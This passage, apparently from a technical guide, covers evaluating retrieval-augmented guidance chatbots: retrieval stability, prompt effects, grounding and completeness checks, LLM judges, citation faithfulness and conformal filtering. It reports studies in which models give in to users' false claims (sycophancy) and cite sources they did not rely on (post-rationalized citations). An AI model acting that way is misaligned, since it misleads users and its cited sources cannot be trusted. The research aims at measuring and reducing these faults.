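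The test used conditions such as "official sources only" and "for beginners", and its score rises when suitable documents move up the ranking under an instruction and down under its opposite. Asking the same model about everything in one question scored 32.9, and asking separate questions scored 47.6. The full system scored 50.9, against a published 33.5 for GPT-4o, but did worse than GPT-4o on a stricter measure. The test didn't grade documents by date, so it provides little evidence about conditions such as "latest edition". Where reliable dates exist, a filter is simpler and needs less computation. Separate questions are more useful for properties nobody has labelled, such as whether a page was written for the public.

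### Testing what a prompt changes

An operator can't tell from the answers alone whether a new prompt changed the search or how the model used the results. A test that distinguishes these effects requires little more than good logs.

1. Fix the questions, the index and the model version. Run the current prompt several times on each question, to see how much the results vary without any change.
2. Change one thing at a time, such as the system prompt, the rewriting instruction, a filter or the user's wording. Include a version of some questions with a wrong guess in it.
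3. For every run, log whether the system searched, the exact query, any filters, the ranked list of passages and the answer. The method of Pezzuti and colleagues for search agents also records the model's written reasoning between searches and keeps the runs that fail.
4. Compare the passages first. Check whether the facts each answer needs are among them, then compare the answers.

Jansen op de Haar and colleagues offer a simple measure for the fourth step, which they call turbulence. If P versions of a question each fetch k passages, and D of all those passages are different from one another, then

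T = (D − k) / (P · k − k)

Three versions that each retrieve five passages can retrieve between five and 15 different passages in total. Five gives a turbulence of 0, nine gives 4/10 = 0.4, and 15 gives 1. Low turbulence means only that the search is stable. A filter that always selected the £400 edition would have no turbulence, so turbulence has to be read alongside coverage, the share of the needed facts that the passages contain. It helps to report the worst result among the versions as well as the average, as the robustness measure in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) does, because each user types only one version.

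If a new prompt changes both the retrieved passages and the answer, the operator can test which change caused the new answer by swapping the prompts and passages. Suppose the answer goes from £500 to £400. The operator gives the model the old prompt with the new passages, then the new prompt with the old passages. If only the first combination produces £400, the fault is in the search. If only the second does, the fault is in how the new prompt made the model use the passages.

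## How prompts change what the model does with the passages

The wording of either the operator's instruction or the user's question can change how the model uses the retrieved passages, so the same passages can lead to different answers. The model's own knowledge can also override a passage or fill a gap in it.

### Documents only, or documents and own knowledge

An operator has to decide whether the model may add its own knowledge to the passages. The choice matters most when the passages don't contain the answer. Suppose the tenant asks how long the repair grant takes to arrive, which the leaflet doesn't cover. With the prompt "Use only these documents", the model should decline to answer. With "Use these documents and what you know", it might answer that such grants usually arrive within six weeks, and the reader couldn't tell that this came from the model.

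The looser instruction is useful because it lets the model explain, for example, what a landlord's written consent usually looks like. The stricter instruction is safer for amounts, deadlines and eligibility rules.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measured how much such instructions matter when the document is wrong. Five models answered factual questions, such as who directed a little-known film, using prompts that included a sentence with a false answer. When instructed to answer "Based ONLY on document", they repeated the false answer almost every time. When instructed to "Use your own knowledge", they still repeated it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

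The study didn't include an instruction that combined the two. It also doesn't show that telling a model to use only the documents stops it from adding other information, because every document contained an answer to the question, and repeating an answer already in the prompt is probably easier than not going beyond the passages. An and colleagues found that models often add information anyway.

Operators who use the strict instruction also need to be thorough about removing old editions, because Ahmed and colleagues found that outdated documents did much more harm under a similar instruction.

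### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

Some wrong passages are more likely than others to override a model's own knowledge. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, each with a passage in which they had altered the answer by varying amounts. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the original passage gave as 30 mg. Without the passage, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It changed its answer to 30 mg when it had the original passage and to 45 mg when an altered passage gave that dose, but it kept its answer of 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg.

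The models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from the truth, and less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. When the model had been right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Claude Opus was no worse at accepting correct passages, since both models adopted the passage's answer about 90% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong.

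A superseded edition is likely to look plausible. The old leaflet's £400 is only a fifth below the correct £500, so there is little to make a model reject it, whereas a misprint of £50,000 might stand out.

Newer models also accept most contradictions when given only a passage. With no instruction about which source to use, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed Jeripity Venkata's false sentences 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These rates are higher than the 2024 ones, but they don't show that models now accept false statements more readily, since the questions and the false statements were different. Two earlier studies that Jeripity Venkata compares illustrate how much the results depend on the material. When a study swapped a name in an existing passage, which left the surrounding text consistent with the original name, models kept their own answer about 47% of the time.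 When another study used fluent passages written to support the false answer, models followed the passage about 96% of the time.

The models followed the false sentence less often when the conversation already contained their own answer. In that set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Well-known facts were harder to override. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence 84.6% of the time for the most obscure subjects and 53.8% for the most popular.

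This resistance is a problem for guidance when the passage is right and the model is out of date. Few pages mention a small local grant, so the model will probably use the leaflet's figure, but it may still give last year's figure for a well-known tax allowance. The risk is greater if the chatbot gave that figure earlier in the conversation, which is another reason to search before the first answer rather than only after the user questions it.

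Sources disagree about whether changeable facts are especially hard to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were more likely to resist a passage when the fact it covered was changeable or disputed, and that this was the strongest and most consistent predictor of resistance, ahead of the fact's popularity. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by how often people had edited each subject's entry in a public database. But those questions were mostly about stable facts, such as a film's director, for which edits are a poor indicator of whether the answer has changed. The first finding seems more relevant to a benefits office that revises its rates every April.

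An operator could try to expose these conflicts by having the model write down its own answer as well as the passage's. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes such a prompt but notes that the model has already seen the passage when it reports what it supposedly believed beforehand. A separate run without the passages would avoid this problem. If the two answers differ, the operator knows which dates to check, though not which answer is out of date.

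### When people prefer a less grounded answer

Instructions can make an answer more grounded without making readers like it more. Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, took 51 questions that students had posted on a mathematics website, such as "How do I multiply fractions?" For each one, a retriever selected a section of a pre-algebra textbook. GPT-3.5 then answered as a tutor for a 13-year-old, with three levels of guidance:

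- No guidance: the prompt left out the textbook section.
- Low guidance: the prompt included the section and said that its examples and language might help, if they were relevant.
- High guidance: the prompt included the section and the instruction "Reference content from this textbook section in your response".

Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked the answers, with three or four assigned to each question. They rated the high-guidance answers as the most grounded but preferred the low-guidance ones. They showed no clear preference between high-guidance answers and those written with no guidance. They didn't find the low-guidance answers significantly more grounded than those written without the textbook, so groundedness can't explain why they preferred them.

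Levonian and colleagues found that the relevance of the section to the question did not predict which answer people preferred. This counts against the explanation that low guidance let the model ignore a section that didn't help, although only a third of the sections were even partly relevant. They also tried instructing the model to repeat the most relevant paragraph in full. The resulting answers scored highest on automatic measures of groundedness but were not adapted to the student.

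This was a small study of an old model, and the raters often disagreed about groundedness. They were also adults judging answers meant for children, and they ranked answers by preference, so the study didn't measure whether students learned anything. Preference could be a poor guide for the grant too, because a tenant may well prefer "Yes, you can get £500" to an answer that mentions the income limit, even if their income is too high to qualify.

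### Questions that suggest their own answer

People often put the answer they expect into the question. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots. About 23% of the messages that asked about treatment were leading questions, such as whether a particular drug would work rather than which drug would be best. Leading questions appeared in about 33% of the conversations that included a treatment question.

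Many of these questions are harmless because the treatment they suggest is sensible. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of them, and both judged the treatment inappropriate in 18, or 24%. Multiplying the two percentages gives an estimate that about 5.5% of treatment messages lead towards an inappropriate treatment (0.23 × 0.24 ≈ 0.055). The estimate is rough because a language model identified the leading questions, and it was right on 88 of the 100 messages checked.

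Grounding the answer reduces the effect of such wording but doesn't remove it. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, built 6,614 pairs of patient questions, each with a positive and a negative version, such as "Does this treatment work?" and "Does this treatment not work?" Both questions in a pair came with the same clinical trial abstracts, taken from published reviews of the evidence. Eight models answered, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each answer implied that the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or left the effect uncertain.

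The two answers in a pair agreed 72.0% of the time. To isolate the effect of framing, Yun and colleagues also had the models answer the positive question twice, and those answers agreed 76.2% of the time. Framing therefore lowered agreement by 4.2 percentage points. This is a real effect, but answers disagreed 23.8% of the time even when the wording stayed the same. The models ran at their default settings, which allow some randomness, so an operator who wants consistent answers would do well to look at those settings before the framing.

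Framing mattered more over a whole conversation. In four-message exchanges that began with a question about the treatment and ended with the user deciding to take or avoid it, agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7%. Plain language did not make the models more sensitive to framing than technical language did. But the researchers supplied the same abstracts each time, so they didn't test whether plain wording retrieves worse passages.

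In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) varied the evidence as well as the question. They used 49 health questions with documents that human assessors had marked as helpful (correct and credible) or harmful (misleading). One question asked whether the drug Dupixent can treat eczema, which it can. In the version that agreed with the evidence, the user had heard this from a doctor and wanted to know how the drug worked. In the version that contradicted the evidence, the user didn't believe the claim and wanted the model to agree with them.

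The table shows how often GPT-4.1 reached the right conclusion on the 27 questions that were not about COVID-19.

| Document in the prompt | User's view agrees with the evidence | Neutral question | User's view contradicts the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Helpful | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| Harmful | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |

A helpful document cut the gap between the two slanted versions from about 26 points to about 4. The quality of the document mattered much more than the framing. Even when the user's view was correct, a harmful document brought the model down to about 51%. Other models varied, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with a helpful document still fell from 98.2% to 84.3% when the user's view was wrong.

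In Amirshahi and colleagues' results for the COVID-19 questions with a helpful document, GPT-5 was right 86.0% of the time when the user's view was correct and 95.8% when it was wrong. This contradicts their statement that every model did best when the user was right and worst when the user was wrong. An operator should therefore measure the effect on the model they use.

### Users who push back

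A user can also challenge an answer after receiving it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Why LLMs Give In*, running 1.2 million trials with five openly downloadable models and 500 medical questions. They wrote a plausible false claim for each question, which the user either included in the first message or raised after the model had answered correctly. In half of the trials, the system prompt contained the verified answer, which is a better passage than most retrievers will find.

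| False claim appears | Without the verified answer | With the verified answer |
|---|---|---|
| In the first message | 3.73% | 1.34% |
| After a correct answer | 7.80% | 6.30% |

Each percentage is the share of trials in which the model gave in to the false claim. Even with the verified answer in its prompt, a model gave in to about one challenge in 16. On questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk, models with the verified answer gave in 13.65% of the time, counting both kinds of trial.

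The second row probably understates how much the verified answer helps. Ping and colleagues kept only the trials in which the model's first answer was right, which would have excluded more trials on hard questions when the model didn't have the verified answer. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, they found that leaving out the verified answer multiplied the odds of giving in by 2.3 after a correct answer and by 4.9 in the first message.

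When the models were given the verified answer, GPT-OSS-120B gave in to 0.25% of later challenges and a DeepSeek model to almost 12%. GPT-OSS-120B also judged all the answers, including its own, but its verdicts agreed closely with those of human raters. Users who claimed to be physicians were more persuasive than laypeople. Invented sources made the models more likely to give in if the user included them in the first question, but less likely if the user included them in a later challenge. This may be because the models spent more of their written reasoning examining the user's evidence when they had already answered.

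In the same reasoning, the model gave in much more often when it wrote many sentences reconsidering its earlier answer. This is only a correlation, but it suggests instructing guidance chatbots to check a user's objection against the passages. If the tenant replies, "My housing officer says partners' income doesn't count", the model should return to the words "total household income" and quote them.

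### The name and layout of a source

The labels and formatting of the passages can also influence which ones the model uses. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers and chose among the results. When items met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the list, every model favoured some websites over others, and the models largely agreed on which. For example, most favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

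The preference could outweigh the user's requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so 2% of the time. When the items came from two sites that the model neither favoured nor avoided, it chose the worse one 19% of the time.

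To check whether a site's name itself mattered, the researchers swapped the sites' names and left the items' titles and descriptions unchanged. Items did better under a favoured name with every model in all three fields, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points.

Instructions to disregard the source didn't help much. In a test where the product descriptions left out the price, a system prompt saying that the web address was unrelated to price changed the favoured site's share by at most 1.3 points. Adding the same price to both descriptions reduced the share by 2.8 to 28.3 points. Claiming that the other retailer was usually cheap reduced it by 7.4 to 22.5 points, but this replaces one assumption with another.

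Expert guidance differs from shopping because it can be right to trust one publisher more than another. But the model might give a well-known publisher's name more weight than whether the guidance applies. For example, if the retriever returns the council's leaflet and a national department's page about a different repair scheme, the model might rely on the national page because of who published it. Adding the area and the eligible group to each passage should help more than telling the model to ignore the publisher. An operator can also repeat the label test by swapping the two bodies' names and checking whether the answer changes.

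Formatting seems to have a smaller effect, mainly on the citations. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, recorded GPT-5.4 as it searched the web and answered everyday questions. They found 113 pairs of documents that both appeared to support the same fact, so the model could have cited either. They rewrote one document in each pair, once as continuous prose and once with headings, short paragraphs and lists or a table, and had the model write the final answer again with everything else unchanged.

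The structured version received an average of 0.50 more citations per answer. The effect on whether a document gets cited at all is less clear, with an estimated increase of 4.5 percentage points and a confidence interval from −1.4 to 10.4. The answers stated the shared facts about as often either way, so the layout mostly changed which page they cited. That could still affect which page people open when a chatbot links to its sources.

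The audit also found that a document's position in the search results affects its chance of being cited less than the raw citation rates suggest. GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of documents that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. But when Selvam and Ghosh swapped the positions of the two documents in a pair, the higher position raised the chance of a citation by only 7.9 percentage points, and in a second set of pairs it made no difference. Most of the gap presumably arose because search engines put better pages first.

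Chance strongly affects these results. When the researchers generated answers again from the same prompt, whether the model cited the document changed in 15% of cases. Someone who compares two prompts using one answer from each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the prompt.

### Two prompts for the same leaflet

An instruction can change the answer even when retrieval has worked. Suppose the retriever returns both passages the tenant needs from the repair-grant leaflet, one with the £500 and the £30,000 limit on total household income, the other with the rule on the landlord's consent.

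The tenant again asks, "I rent my flat and earn £24,000. Can I get the repair grant?" Both prompts tell the model to use only these passages, and each adds one more instruction. The outputs are invented to illustrate the difference.

| Added instruction | Invented output |
|---|---|
| "Give a short, reassuring answer." | "Good news! Your £24,000 is under the £30,000 limit, so you can get £500 once your landlord agrees." |
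| "Start with any condition that the user's message doesn't settle. Ask for missing facts before saying whether the user qualifies." | "It depends on your household's total income, which must be no more than £30,000. Does anyone else in your home have an income? If you're within the limit and your landlord consents, the grant is £500." |

The first output mentions the amount, the limit and the landlord, so it would pass a quick check for missing facts. But it compares the limit with only the tenant's earnings, so a tenant whose partner earns £9,000 would wrongly expect the money. The instruction to reassure works much like a leading question, because it pushes the model towards a yes before it has the facts to support one.

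The second output is right whether or not there is a partner. It also puts the condition in the first sentence, which would help the readers LITRG worried about, who stop after the first line. It is longer, but a correct answer can be short, such as "Yes, if your household's total income is no more than £30,000 and your landlord consents". The CitizenQuery results don't show whether brevity makes answers less accurate, and in this example the demand for reassurance reduces accuracy more than brevity does.

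Asking for conditions first can produce a long list, because real guidance may have a dozen of them. A reader who has to get through them all may give up, so the instruction covers only those that the message leaves open. The instruction also can't recover a condition that the retriever missed, so an answer without the income limit could still look careful and complete.

An operator can compare the two prompts with the same kind of repeated test used for a change to the search, but with these passages fixed. The most useful measure is how often the answer applies the £30,000 limit to the whole household, across questions where the tenant lives alone, mentions a partner's earnings or doesn't mention the household.

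## Checking an answer against its sources

After the model writes an answer, a person or a program can compare it with the retrieved passages to measure groundedness, and with a list of facts it should contain to measure completeness.

### Counting claims and facts

To measure groundedness, the checker splits the answer into claims, looks for support for each one in the passages, and divides the number of supported claims by the total. To measure completeness, someone who knows the guidance lists the facts an adequate answer needs, and the checker calculates the share of them that the answer contains.

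Take again the tenant with the old £400 leaflet, who needs all four of the current leaflet's rules. One system's reply makes five claims:

1. The grant pays £500.
2. It pays nothing if total household income exceeds £30,000.
3. Tenants need the landlord's consent.
4. The 2026 edition replaces one that paid £400.
5. The money arrives within six weeks.

The leaflet supports the first four claims but doesn't mention timing, so groundedness is 4/5 = 0.8. The answer includes all four needed facts, so completeness is 1.0.

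A second system replies, "You can get £500." Most checkers would treat this as the claim that the grant pays £500, which the leaflet supports, so groundedness is 1.0. Completeness is only 1/4 = 0.25, and for a household on £32,000 the answer is wrong. An operator who compared the two systems on groundedness alone would choose the second.

The scores also depend on how the checker words and counts the claims. A stricter checker might read "You can get £500" as a claim that this tenant qualifies, which the leaflet doesn't support, and score it 0. Padding can raise the score. If the first reply had begun by repeating that the tenant rents a flat and earns £24,000, and the checker had counted those as two more supported claims, groundedness would have risen to 6/7 ≈ 0.86, even though the reply still included the invented six weeks.

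Like coverage, completeness gives every fact the same weight. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in a test of answers about images. Human annotators listed the relevant facts for each question and marked some as essential, and only the essential facts count towards completeness. For most questions about the grant, the income limit would be essential and the old edition's amount would not. When Cheng and colleagues checked their automated scoring against human scoring, they set the pass mark at half of the essential facts. An answer that gives the amount and the landlord's consent but omits the income limit would still pass, because it has two of the three essential facts.

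A system can measure groundedness on every live answer, since the check needs only the answer and the passages. Measuring completeness requires a list of facts for each question, so in practice operators can do it only on a fixed set of test questions. The list should come from the full guidance, because a list drawn from the retrieved passages would omit any fact the retriever missed.

### Automating the check

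Two kinds of model can do the comparison automatically. An entailment model is usually small and only classifies whether one text implies another. It needs little enough compute to run on every claim. A language-model judge is a general model that receives the passages, the answer and an instruction to look for unsupported claims. It can handle longer documents and more complicated wording, but it needs more compute, and its result can vary between runs.

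Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses judges of the second kind. According to Google DeepMind (2024), it has 1,719 examples, each with a document, a request and a system instruction to answer only from the document. In the current version, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each judge every answer, and the score is the average of their results. An answer passes only if every claim that needs support has it, so the five-claim reply about the grant would fail. The judges also fail answers that avoid the question, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" in reply to a request for the main reasons revenue fell.

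Cheng and colleagues compared the two judges with human ratings of 320 answers. They published rates, from which these counts follow:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded answers that the judge caught | 33 of 68 | 46 of 68 |
| Grounded answers that the judge wrongly flagged | 42 of 252 | 69 of 252 |

Gemini and GPT-5 were the best judges tested, on a measure that gives grounded and ungrounded answers equal weight, but Gemini missed more than half of the ungrounded answers and GPT-5 missed about a third. Gemini agreed with people on 76% of all answers and GPT-5 on 72%, while a judge that passed every answer would have scored 79%. When most answers are grounded, overall agreement is a poor measure of whether a judge can find the ungrounded ones.

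False alarms also matter if the system acts on the verdicts. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 27% of the grounded answers when judging whole answers, and a judge might do better on single claims. But a guardrail that deletes every flagged claim could delete the income limit and leave the £500, making the answer more dangerous while its groundedness score stayed high. It is safer to have the model rewrite the answer or to send the reader to the official page.

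Repeating the judgment helps with random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Bako, Min and colleagues (2026) found in *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* that single judgments of the same output disagreed about 15% of the time, so they ran the judge three times and took the majority verdict.

Few developers publish this kind of evidence. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 157 health-care studies and found that 41 measured groundedness and 22 verified evidence at a fine-grained level. Of the 157 studies, 41 used language-model judges, and only 15 of those reported any measure to control the judge's bias.

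An operator can test a judge before relying on it by having people who know the guidance mark a hundred or so answers. Some should contain planted errors of the kind that matter most, such as "your income" where the leaflet has "total household income". The operator should then count separately the bad answers the judge caught and the good answers it flagged.

### Where current models stand

In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on FACTS Grounding, at 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. These results predate the strongest models of December 2026.

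One unsupported claim fails the whole answer, so a model can score 74% even if far fewer than a quarter of its claims are unsupported. If an answer made ten claims and each had a 97% chance of being grounded, independently of the others, the whole answer would pass 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% of the time. The judges may also be too harsh. People found 79% of the 320 comparison answers grounded, while the two judges would have passed an average of 70%.

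Newer models aren't reliably better at grounding. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro at recalling facts from its own knowledge but five points lower on grounding, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. An operator who upgrades the model should measure groundedness again.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes a separate leaderboard run by the software company Vectara. It originally relied on a purpose-built detection model instead of a general judge. In a May 2026 snapshot reproduced by CodingFleet (2026), the hallucination rate was 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a slightly lower rate of 9.8%. The two leaderboards use different tasks and scoring, so their figures aren't comparable, but both show strong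 models adding unsupported material even when the right document is in the prompt.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

Most guidance chatbots attach citations to their answers. Citation correctness means that the cited passage supports the claim it is attached to. A checker can test this the same way as groundedness, by comparing each claim with its cited passage alone. This check is needed because the models that Kim and colleagues tested cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones.

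Citation faithfulness is whether the model relied on the cited passage when it made the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation of document a for statement s faithful if three conditions hold:

- a is one of the retrieved documents.
- a supports s.
- a had a causal effect on s.

Every faithful citation is therefore correct, but a citation can be correct without being faithful. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its own knowledge and then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The reader would see the same answer and citation if the model had relied on the page. Some systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, so their citations can be correct but never faithful.

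The difference between correctness and faithfulness matters when guidance changes. If the model takes the £500 from its own knowledge and cites the leaflet because the figures match, the answer is still correct this year. But if the next edition changes the amount to £600, the model may still answer £500. A correctness check would catch the error then, but the operator could have found the problem earlier with a faithfulness test.

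Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to write grounded answers with citations. The model answered each question using five documents retrieved from Wikipedia. The researchers took a short statement for which the model had cited a source, usually two to four tokens (words or parts of words) long, added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The document with the proper evidence was normally still in the prompt, so a model that relied on that evidence would not need to cite the altered one.

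*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) reproduced the test with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer and cited that summary.

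The table shows how often each model cited the altered document for the statement in question. Both columns use questions from the Natural Questions collection.

| Altered document | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question or chosen at random | 12% | 10.8% |
| Relevant, but not cited in the first answer | 57% | 14.0% |
| Cited in the first answer for something else | 55% | 13.0% |

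Khan and Bhuyan summarise their main result, the middle row, as about one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions. That fits two of their three Wikipedia collections. The figure was 9.1%, or one in eleven, on the third and 2.9% on a collection of web pages.

They also added a control that the original study lacked. They compared each result with what the model does when the planted words are absent:

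effect = share citing the document with the planted words − share citing it without them

In the middle row, removing the planted words restores the original prompt exactly. The model's settings made it give the same answer to the same prompt every time, and that answer didn't cite the document. The control is therefore zero by design, so subtracting it didn't cause the drop from 57% to 14%.

In a looser count, the researchers plant words in a document that the model already cites for something else, then count any citation of that document anywhere in the answer. The rate is 79% to 90%. In the control, without the planted words, it is 100%, because they chose documents the model had already cited. The high rates are therefore not evidence of post-rationalization.

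Part of the gap between 57% and 14% comes from the scoring. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer, 63% to 70% of the total. Counting every case, as Khan and Bhuyan did, would lower the 57% to between 36% and 40%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the models, prompts and planted words. The two models behaved much alike with unrelated documents, so they differ mainly in how they handle relevant ones. Command R+ selects which documents to cite before it drafts the answer and inserts the citations in a final step, which may make it easier to mislead.

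Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training a model to answer correctly makes its citations more faithful. They tested three search agents that other researchers had built by training the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers. None of the three cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, and one was three percentage points worse on the web pages. The study would probably have detected a change of seven points, so a smaller benefit is possible. The agents also had to use fixed passages, whereas in training they had searched for themselves. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the reward did not depend on whether the model cited the passage it had used.

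Both studies measure how easily a few planted words can move a citation, which is not quite the same as the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage could be obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage now contains the words of the claim. A citation that doesn't move could also be post-rationalized. I would not use either headline figure to estimate the share of a guidance chatbot's citations that are unfaithful.

 

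An operator can test more directly whether an answer relies on the passage by changing the £500 to £550 in a test copy of the leaflet and asking the question again. If the answer changes to £550, it depended on the passage. If the model still answers £500 and cites the leaflet, the figure probably came from its training data. The change should be small, because models are more likely to reject an implausible figure.

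### Requiring exact quotations

The checks so far all depend on a person or a model to judge meaning. If the system has to quote its source, ordinary software can check a quotation without judging meaning. It searches the source for the quoted words and rejects the quotation if they aren't there.

Bako and colleagues built this into a system for customer-support staff at Airbnb. Claude Opus 4.7 reads a support case, searches the company's internal articles and drafts steps for a human specialist, with quotations as evidence. A program compares each quotation with the article it cites and allows differences only in spacing and punctuation style. All 1,769 quotations in a test on 132 real cases passed, which is to be expected because the program rejects any that fail. The researchers didn't log how many it rejected.

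The more informative test is whether a specialist could work out the approved procedure from the quotations. A language-model judge found that this was possible in 110 cases, or 83.3%, and judged the drafted steps equivalent to the approved ones in 131. In at least 21 cases, then, the judge considered the advice right but the quotations didn't fully support it. When Bako and colleagues inspected the failures, they mostly found steps that experienced staff know but that the articles leave out. The one wrong answer gave steps for the wrong phase of the case, although its quotations had passed the check like all the others.

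A chatbot at University College London Hospitals goes further and shows only the guideline's own text. In *Clean & Clear*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, choose the relevant guideline and then output only line numbers. The software then displays those lines of the guideline. The model can't invent a dose because it doesn't write any of the text shown.

The chatbot can still choose the wrong lines. In automatic tests on six guidelines, with five runs combined for each question, it found every line the researchers considered necessary. But on average only 43% of the lines it returned were necessary, and for one guideline only 10% were. When asked for the dose of a blood-pressure drug, it first listed blood-pressure targets for the next two days. A doctor can skip these, but a member of the public may not know which lines matter.

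Seven doctors then tried the chatbot, running each question once. They found a major omission in one of 39 answers to set questions and in one answer to a question of their own. The chatbot took 34 seconds for three questions, including typing, compared with 90 seconds for a manual search. The guidelines were short, averaging 47 lines, and a longer handbook would make it harder to choose the right guidelines.

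An exact match proves only that the words are in the stored copy of the source. The copy may be inaccurate, or the words may be the wrong ones to quote. Ive and colleagues extracted their guidelines from PDF files with text-recognition software and corrected the errors by hand. The chatbot would have reproduced any error they missed. A quotation from the superseded grant leaflet would also pass the check if that edition were still in the index. "It pays nothing" would pass too, because those words appear in the current leaflet, but without the rest of the sentence they are false for most applicants. Requiring whole sentences prevents that error, but a quotation could still omit a condition in the next sentence.

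Exact numbers can go wrong in the same way. *ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a chatbot for American diabetes guidelines that rejects any claim without a citation and any numeric threshold that doesn't exactly match the retrieved text. In the paper's demonstration, a man has a fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL. The chatbot retrieved the correct range for prediabetes, 100 to 125, but its answer still classified 130 as prediabetes. A result of 130 is above that range and indicates diabetes if a second test confirms it.

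Nananukul and Kejriwal report 96% accuracy on 30 questions, but only 19 answers were fully correct. The figure also counts ten incomplete answers as accurate. Ordinary code could have caught the glucose error by comparing 130 with 125 if the system had stored both as numbers. Code could also check the grant's income limit, but only if the tenant had given the household's total income.

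## What a statistical guarantee covers

A checker that catches most errors in a test may catch fewer next month. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that lets the operator choose an error rate, then sets a filter proven to keep the share of answers containing an error at or below that rate. The proof applies to the average over questions and depends on an assumption about where the questions come from.

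### Setting the threshold

The method has four ingredients:

- A calibration set is a collection of n questions that the system has already answered, with every claim in the answers labelled correct or incorrect.
- Each claim has a score, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be correct.
- The error rate α is the share of answers that the operator will allow to contain an error, such as 0.1.
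- The threshold is the score a claim must exceed to stay in the answer.

For each calibration question, the operator finds the incorrect claim with the highest score and calls that score V. A threshold of V or more would delete every error in that answer. If the answer has no errors, V counts as lower than any possible score. The operator then sorts the n values of V from lowest to highest and takes the one with rank

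k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration questions and an α of 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th value in order becomes the threshold. From then on, the system deletes every claim that scores at or below it.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proved what this achieves for language models:

Pr(every claim left in a new answer is correct) ≥ 1 − α

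The theorem assumes that the new question and the calibration questions are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds if they are all random draws from the same stream of users' questions.

Under exchangeability, the new question's V is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the 99 others, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case it is no higher than the threshold, and the filter deletes every error in the new answer. This proof works for any model and any score, but a poor score gives errors high values, so the threshold rises and the filter deletes more correct claims.

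A very small calibration set makes the method useless. With 18 questions and an α of 0.05, k is 19, but there are only 18 values, so the system has to delete everything.

### How much of the answer survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 without documents, using 50 questions from each of three collections. They labelled the claims by hand and scored each one by how many of five fresh answers repeated it. For requests to write a short biography, only about a quarter of the original answers were error-free. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. For questions typed into Google, filtering raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims.

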